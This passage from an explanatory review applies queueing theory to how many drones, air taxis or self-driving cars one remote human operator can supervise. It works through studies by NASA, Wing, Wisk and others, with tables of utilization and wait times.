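This S-shaped curve stays close to zero for the first few seconds, climbs steeply around five seconds, and then levels off. Spending three seconds on each of the ten tasks would earn a total of 1.2. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which earns 3.7.

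The same work considers a case with no time limit but a penalty of 0.02 per second for every pending task. With seven or more tasks pending, the penalty that builds up while the operator works on one exceeds the reward for it, however long the operator spends. An operator who starts with ten tasks should therefore drop four immediately, then spend 6.8 seconds on the first of the remaining six and 8.9 on the last, when no others are waiting. Dropping tasks makes sense only if the mission can do without them, as with one image among hundreds.

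### Several operators and requests that cannot wait

Some requests cannot wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) considers self-driving cars that merge onto a highway. If a car on the ramp and a car on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds, a remote supervisor takes over the merging car until it has joined the traffic. If all supervisors are busy, the car merges without one.

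The share of requests that find everybody busy follows from the balance argument used for the finite-source queue. Let a be the offered load, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time. With n supervisors busy, services end n times as fast as with one, so the share of time with n busy is a/n times the share with n − 1 busy. The weights for 0, 1, 2 and 3 busy supervisors are then 1, a, a²/2 and a³/6. With k supervisors, the share of requests missed is

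missed = (a^k / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k / k!)

The Erlang loss formula, which comes from telephone engineering, gives the fraction of requests that operators miss. An operator with an offered load of 0.5 misses 0.5/1.5, or 33% of requests. Five operators who share a load of 2.5 have the same load per person but miss 0.81/11.67, or 7%.

| Operators in the pool | Offered load | Requests missed |
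|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.8% |

When five operators work separately, one can miss requests while another sits idle. Pooling the operators prevents this. Sharing helps just as much when requests can wait. At 50% utilization with exponential service times averaging a minute, requests to a single operator wait an average of 60 seconds. When five operators share one queue at the same utilization, the average wait is 3 seconds.

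Larger pools also need fewer supervisors per unit of load to meet strict safety targets. At an offered load of 2.5, missing no more than one request in a thousand takes nine supervisors, each busy 28% of the time. At ten times that load, it takes 41 supervisors, each busy 61% of the time, rather than the 90 that proportional scaling would require.

The formula holds even when requests arrive faster than one supervisor can serve them, because missed requests never form a queue. Hickert and colleagues state it only for slower arrivals, which would rule out the pool of five above. If requests arrive at random, the share missed depends on service times only through their average, unlike the mean wait in a queue. Their concern that exponential service times are unrealistic, since no merge takes zero seconds, therefore matters less than they suggest. A bigger concern is a rainstorm that triggers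 requests from many cars at once, which would overwhelm a pool that seems large enough for the average load.

Their main proposal is to reduce the number of requests for supervision. If self-driving cars on the highway cannot communicate with the merging car, adding more of them creates more merges to supervise and requires more supervisors. If they share their planned paths and make room, they calculate that reliability improves by orders of magnitude and that each supervisor can cover more cars as self-driving cars become more common. The analysis assumes that supervisors drive as well as a capable, attentive driver once they take over, and it allows five to eight seconds for the takeover.

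### Teams and the cost of coordination

The formulas for pools assume that any operator can take any request without a handover, but an operator who does not know the vehicle needs time to learn its situation. If that adds 15 seconds to a 60-second service, the pool of five misses 12% of requests instead of 7%. The pool would still miss fewer requests than five operators working alone until the service time reached about 135 seconds.

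When a team divides the work by type, each job passes from one person to the next and may have to wait for each of them. Suppose a target appears every minute on average, and an operator must identify it and then respond with either aid or an attack, equally often. Each step takes 30 seconds on average, and the times between arrivals and for each step are exponentially distributed. If one specialist identifies all targets, another gives aid and a third attacks, the first is busy 50% of the time and the other two are busy 25% each. A target then waits a total of 40 seconds on average. If each of the three operators instead handles a third of the targets from start to finish, all three are busy 33% of the time and a target waits about 23 seconds.

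Talking makes the gap much wider. If the specialist spends ten seconds telling a colleague about each target, and the colleague spends ten seconds listening, the specialist's utilization rises to 67%. The conversation takes 20 seconds of the team's time per target, but it raises the total wait for a target from 40 seconds to 100. Of the added 60 seconds, 50 are spent in line for the specialist, who was already the busiest person.

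Mekdeci and Cummings tested teams of three people, each with three vehicles, who identified targets as friendly or hostile and then sent a second vehicle with aid or weapons. In some teams each person had three vehicles of the same type, and in others each had one for surveillance, one with aid and one with weapons. The researchers also varied how often targets appeared, which gave four conditions, and measured the time from a target's appearance until the team had dealt with it. Their simulation, which included communication and team structure, matched the human results within the 95% confidence intervals in all four conditions.

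Matching those times does not show how much time coordination takes, because a simulation with too little time for messages and too much for services could produce the same totals. Mekdeci and Cummings say they need more data before they can trust the model to predict new cases.

Their simulation, like Nehme's, requires the time when each request begins. These times can't always be observed in a search for disaster victims, where a victim can come into a robot's camera view without anyone noticing. McDonald (2010), in *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles*, an undergraduate thesis at MIT, extended the method to teams in this situation. McDonald fitted the simulation to an earlier experiment by Lewis, Wang and colleagues and compared the numbers of victims that the simulated and real teams found and lost. This again tested whether the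 simulation could replicate existing results, not whether it could predict new ones. McDonald concluded that discrete-event simulation can represent a team even when nobody can observe its tasks arriving.

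## Estimates for remote pilots and fielded drones

McDonald had to model tasks whose start times nobody could observe. Radio calls are easier to model because recordings show when each one starts and ends, and because remote pilots make them at known points of a flight, such as the edge of an airport's airspace. Saephan and Sadler, at NASA's Ames Research Center, used such recordings to estimate how many air taxis one remote pilot could handle by radio.

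### Radio calls for four to twelve air taxis

The recordings came from a 2022 experiment in which twelve licensed pilots, averaging about 5,000 hours in the cockpit, managed four or twelve simulated air taxis from the ground. The taxis flew between San Jose's airport and San Francisco's ferry terminal, through airspace controlled from Palo Alto and San Francisco airports. A northbound flight required seven calls: one to request departure, two to request permission to cross an airport's airspace, three to report leaving a control zone, and one to request landing.

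Saephan and Sadler timed each call from the moment the pilot pressed the transmit button to the end of the exchange, so the times include the controller's reply. They left out 42 of 1,117 calls, mostly because the pilot had skipped the readback or combined several calls into one.

| Type of call | Mean length, 4 aircraft | Mean length, 12 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 20.1 s | 16.8 s |
| Landing | 18.6 s | 16.1 s |
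| Crossing an airspace | 17.0 s | 15.9 s |
| Leaving a zone | 9.6 s | 9.4 s |
| All calls | 14.6 s | 13.6 s |

Calls of every type were shorter when the pilot had 12 aircraft. The experiment tested no team sizes between 4 and 12, so Saephan and Sadler estimated call lengths for those sizes with a gently falling curve. They based its form on a 2018 study by Monk and colleagues, in which pilots with 1, 3 and 5 aircraft made calls averaging 8.6, 8.2 and 7.9 seconds.

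Saephan and Sadler simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each team size to find out how often calls arise. Every aircraft started at a random place on the route, and a call joined the queue whenever an aircraft passed a checkpoint. The simulated pilot took the calls in order, with no pause between them. They counted the calls and put the resulting rate into the open-queue (M/M/1) formulas.

| Aircraft | Utilization | Mean wait for a call | Longest line in a session, on average |
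|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

Saephan and Sadler use a lower limit of 40% on utilization as well as the upper limit of 70%. Earlier research had found worse performance outside this range. Utilization stays within it when a pilot handles six to ten aircraft, though Saephan and Sadler caution that these limits may not hold for remote pilots.

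Average utilization also doesn't show long stretches of unbroken work. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot was on the radio for eleven and a half minutes without a break, compared with 59 seconds in a session with four. Saephan and Sadler saw longer lines in the least busy sessions than in typical ones because the calls came in clumps. They compared only one session of each kind for teams of 4, 8 and 12, so this pattern could be due to chance.

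### How far to trust the waits

The published rates imply that each aircraft needs a call roughly every 207 seconds, whatever the team size. Readers can use that interval and the call lengths to recalculate the waits under other assumptions.

| Aircraft | Published wait | Open queue with the measured spread of call lengths | Finite-source queue, if aircraft stopped at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
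| 4 | 6 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 6 | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| 10 | 30 s | 17 s | 14 s |
| 12 | 56 s | 32 s | 19 s |

Scripted calls vary too little in length for the M/M/1 formula, and the simulation also suggests that the formula overstates the queue. With 12 aircraft, the formula gives an average of 3.3 calls in line, but the longest line in each simulated session averaged only 5.3 calls. A line that grows and empties over half an hour is unlikely to average so close to its peak.

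Fixed checkpoints also make the calls less random than the formula assumes. Saephan and Sadler argue that calls from many aircraft at different places on the route look random to the pilot even though each aircraft's calls are regularly spaced. This is a fair approximation, but an aircraft that has just called will not call again for a while, so the calls bunch less than random ones would. Departures could have the opposite effect if a company sent its taxis off in pairs, because the two would reach every checkpoint together and their calls would collide.

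An open queue suits the simulated taxis because each one flies on to its next checkpoint, where another call is due, even if its last call is still waiting. Real air taxis would sometimes have to wait for an answer before continuing, like the drones in the finite-source queue. A taxi on the landing pad needs permission to depart, and one that reaches San Francisco's airspace without a clearance has to slow down or turn away. The queue for radio calls would then be shorter than the open model predicts, but the flights would be late.

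These corrections all shorten the waits, but the model also leaves out work that lengthens them and could matter more. If the pilot needs three seconds to turn from one call to the next, utilization stays between 40% and 70% with five to eight aircraft instead of six to ten. If checking the map, the route and the battery brings the extra work to ten seconds per call, the range falls to four or five aircraft. The model also leaves out calls repeated because of mistakes, and pilots in the experiment often used the wrong callsign or frequency.

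The experiment supports the top of the range better than the middle. Pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the maximum of the scale, which agrees with a model that puts them above 70% from radio calls alone, but nobody tested six, eight or ten aircraft. The experiment also recorded pilots' response times, but Saephan and Sadler do not compare them with the predicted waits.

The estimated call lengths for teams of between four and twelve aircraft are a minor weakness by themselves, because call length varies by less than a second across the whole curve. They become a problem if a pilot with ten aircraft works differently from a pilot with four.

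### Does the job change between four aircraft and ten?

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. The team first flew five drones at once with one supervisor for each, then simulated supervisors who monitored several. They also showed operators still mock-ups of a display with ten vehicles, and the operators worried about the amount of information. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reported on the paper the team presented in January 2026.

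The operators also said that they could not watch several vehicles at once and would have to leave routine work to the automation to be free for emergencies. This agrees with the single-server model for problems that need thought. It also suggests that the model's input changes with team size in a way that a smooth curve through radio-call times cannot capture. The recommended range of six to ten aircraft is where the Langley team expects this change.

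The evidence for a limit of four aircraft is thin because it consists of opinions about still pictures. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation, took it as the first practical indication that more than four would be problematic. Michael Politowicz, one of the paper's co-authors, was more cautious, telling the magazine that results from one kind of drone operation may not apply to another because the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

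### Exceptions instead of aircraft

A working group that NASA set up with industry, regulators and universities studies "m:N operations", in which m pilots share N aircraft. The research company Aptima organises the group's meetings. Its *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a subgroup that writes the ratio as m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions, the events in which a person has to step in.

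Arguably, how often each aircraft needs help matters more than how many aircraft there are. If 20 drones each need an operator for two minutes in every 100, they create 40 minutes of work per 100 minutes. A fleet of 100 drones that each need two minutes in every 500 creates the same amount of work, and its requests wait about as long. A regulator therefore learns little from an operator-to-drone ratio of 1:20 or 1:100 without knowing how often each drone needs help.

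Rare but long exceptions also lengthen the queue because they make service times uneven. Suppose an operator gets a routine request every minute on average and always spends 20 seconds on it. In the open queue, requests wait an average of 5 seconds. If a 15-minute emergency also happens once in five hours, emergencies take up only 5% of the operator's time, but the average wait rises to 42 seconds.

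Politowicz told the group's July 2025 meeting that Langley's remedy is to hand off an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it. In the example, a colleague who took every emergency would bring the average wait back to 5 seconds. As with the shared pools of operators described earlier, this works only if the colleague is free and the handover is quick. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the same meeting that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were unclear.

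The argument applies best when pilots receive almost no routine requests, but they still have to handle radio calls. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, reports another subgroup's view that voice contact with controllers could be a barrier to such operations. Its members discussed flying under rules that need no clearance, having controllers approve certain areas in advance, and giving an aircraft its own pilot when necessary. The paper presents these as ideas, not recommendations. If they worked, they would remove most of the queue that Saephan and Sadler modelled, leaving only the exceptions.

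Calculating the remaining load requires knowing how often exceptions happen. By July 2025, the subgroup had a classification of exceptions that covered seven characteristics, but it still had to add likelihood. It planned to use NASA's queueing work to simulate how exceptions pile up. Aptima (2026) announced in February that the renamed working group would meet in March. The announcement also described simulations that could run a scenario thousands of times, letting a company test its operation before applying for certification. Samantha Emerson, who leads the project at Aptima, said that the safe ratio also depends on other air traffic and the size of the area the operator watches.

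### One pilot with 76 delivery drones

The best evidence that the number of drones alone matters little comes from Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six Wing pilots in the company's simulator. Each pilot supervised deliveries around Dallas for an hour with about 30 drones in the air, and for another hour with an average of 76. Both sessions included one encounter with a crewed aircraft, then two overlapping encounters, then bad weather. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, voice and other signals.

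The researchers found no significant difference in overall workload, which mostly stayed in the normal range, and wrote that the result debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Six people are too few for so strong a conclusion. All of them did the busier session second, when practice could have offset a heavier load. The number of drones also fell from about 90 in the first week of testing to 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

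The study included a forecast made with a simulation tool called IMPRINT Pro, which normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues replaced that rule with a curve:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here a is the workload of monitoring one drone and n is the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the estimated monitoring workload by 17%, whereas the original rule would raise it by 153%. Even so, the simulation predicted average workloads of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, on a scale where 60 means overload. These predictions were well above the pilots' measured workload, even after the designers had corrected the tool for how efficiently people scan a screen.

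A likely reason is that Wing's drones need little service from the pilot. They handle many surprises without help, and when the weather turns bad, the pilot pauses the whole system in a single action that takes as long for 76 drones as for 30. Queue delay therefore barely grows with fleet size.

The pilots also showed awareness delay. When the experimenters changed the text of the weather report about two minutes into the last task, the pilots often took some time to notice. A few had not paused deliveries when the experimenters next questioned them, more than two minutes after the change. Such delays do not raise workload, so a workload study can miss their importance. They also matter more in a larger fleet, because every drone in the air flies into the same wind.

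### When one event affects several drones

Exceptions can arrive together even when the drones are otherwise independent. NASA researchers studied this in simulated food deliveries over San Diego, where each pilot supervised 12 drones and temporary no-fly zones closed part of a route. Each closure affected two or four drones. If a new route takes 45 seconds to enter, the affected drones wait an average of 22.5 seconds for the pilot's attention when there are two and 67.5 seconds when there are four, although each closure is a single event.

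*Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023) used data from ten of these pilots to predict their workload ratings. The program used measurements such as the number of new routes uploaded and the time to the first upload to predict whether a rating fell in the upper or lower half. It was right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing.

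The best predictors of effort were the number of drones the closure affected and the time to the first upload. The time to the first upload helped predict all four ratings. Chandarana and colleagues point out that it includes the time an operator takes to shift attention, so the finding is consistent with the idea that reorienting to a vehicle is demanding.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. Ten pilots with four trials each give only 40 ratings per scale, and the researchers used the same data to choose the best of all combinations of seven measurements for each scale. They also mixed the trials at random, so the program could be trained and tested on different trials from the same pilot.

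The team logged the response and service times that a queueing model needs, but these times do not apply to ordinary work. Because of the pandemic, the pilots watched the screen by video and spoke every command to a researcher, who entered it.

### Wisk's simulation with three air taxis

In July 2026 Wisk (2026), Boeing's air taxi company, announced that it and NASA had simulated one supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft. The aircraft flew instrument routes between two airports near San Francisco, and air traffic controllers used their normal procedures to talk to the supervisors. Brinkmann reported in Aerospace America that the simulations lasted four days. Wisk told the magazine that supervisors sometimes faced more than one emergency at a time, and that an emergency could mean a missed approach and a landing at another airport.

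Wisk says the teams recorded supervisors' response times to radio calls, task delays, awareness and workload, but its announcement gives no values for these measures. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that the company considers the ratio essential to affordable air taxis, so Wisk has a commercial interest in showing that it is feasible. Outsiders cannot check the claim that the ratio is feasible without knowing the measured delays and the longest acceptable delay. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated.

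Saephan and Sadler's figures suggest roughly what such a test would have to show. At their call rate, three aircraft would keep a pilot on the radio about 21% of the time. Routine calls would leave plenty of time free, so whether the ratio is workable depends on overlapping emergencies.

### Ratios that regulators allow

At the working group's 2025 meeting, regulators described the ratios of drones to operators already in use. New Zealand allows up to three crop-spraying drones per operator. Hately said that delivery and inspection flights in Europe typically have four drones per operator and that some operators fly as many as ten. At one European light show, two pilots flew 600 drones with four observers and a project manager. In the United States, seven companies were making drone deliveries under the rules for commercial air carriers, up from the five that Saephan and Sadler counted in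 November 2024.

These numbers are what regulators permit, not measured limits. In Europe, the permitted number depends on a risk assessment and on the workload the regulator expects, including in emergencies. A light show can have as many as 300 drones per pilot because the drones follow one programme and none needs a separate decision from the pilot. The regulators gave no figures for how often a drone needs its operator, how long the operator takes, or how long the drone waits, so their ratios cannot be used to test the models in earlier sections.

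Uncrewed boats are at an earlier stage. In October 2024, the University of New Hampshire and the US ocean agency NOAA ran two survey vessels at once in the Gulf of Maine. In *User Interface and Watchstation Improvements Required for Multi-vehicle USV Operations*, Schmidt and Bergeron (2025) list the operators' mental load among the questions the mission was meant to answer.

### Military aircraft

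Military supervisors already track several tactical drones at once, but they work under different conditions from delivery pilots. Chris Lyman of the US Army's aviation research centre said at the 2025 meeting that soldiers may have to take over a drone while doing another job, that several systems with different controls operate at the same time, and that an enemy jams the links. He also said the Army had found it could integrate at most 16 tasks or actions at that time. Converting that limit into a number of aircraft would require knowing how often each task arises and how long it takes.

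Jamming adds a delay that the usual categories of queue, interaction and awareness delay don't include. A drone that has lost its link may need help for ten minutes before the operator can know. When the link comes back, all the drones that got into trouble in the meantime request help at the same time.

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets that fly alongside them. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports Shield AI's statement that its software flew several such jets in formation on 26 October 2026, weeks after an F-22 pilot had directed one. Software that keeps aircraft in formation removes a large class of requests because nobody has to steer, but it does not settle how many jets a pilot could direct while also flying a fighter. If flying takes half of the pilot's attention, a decision that takes 20 seconds at a desk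 takes about 40 in the cockpit, and a jets-per-pilot ratio measured at a ground station would be too high for a fighter pilot.
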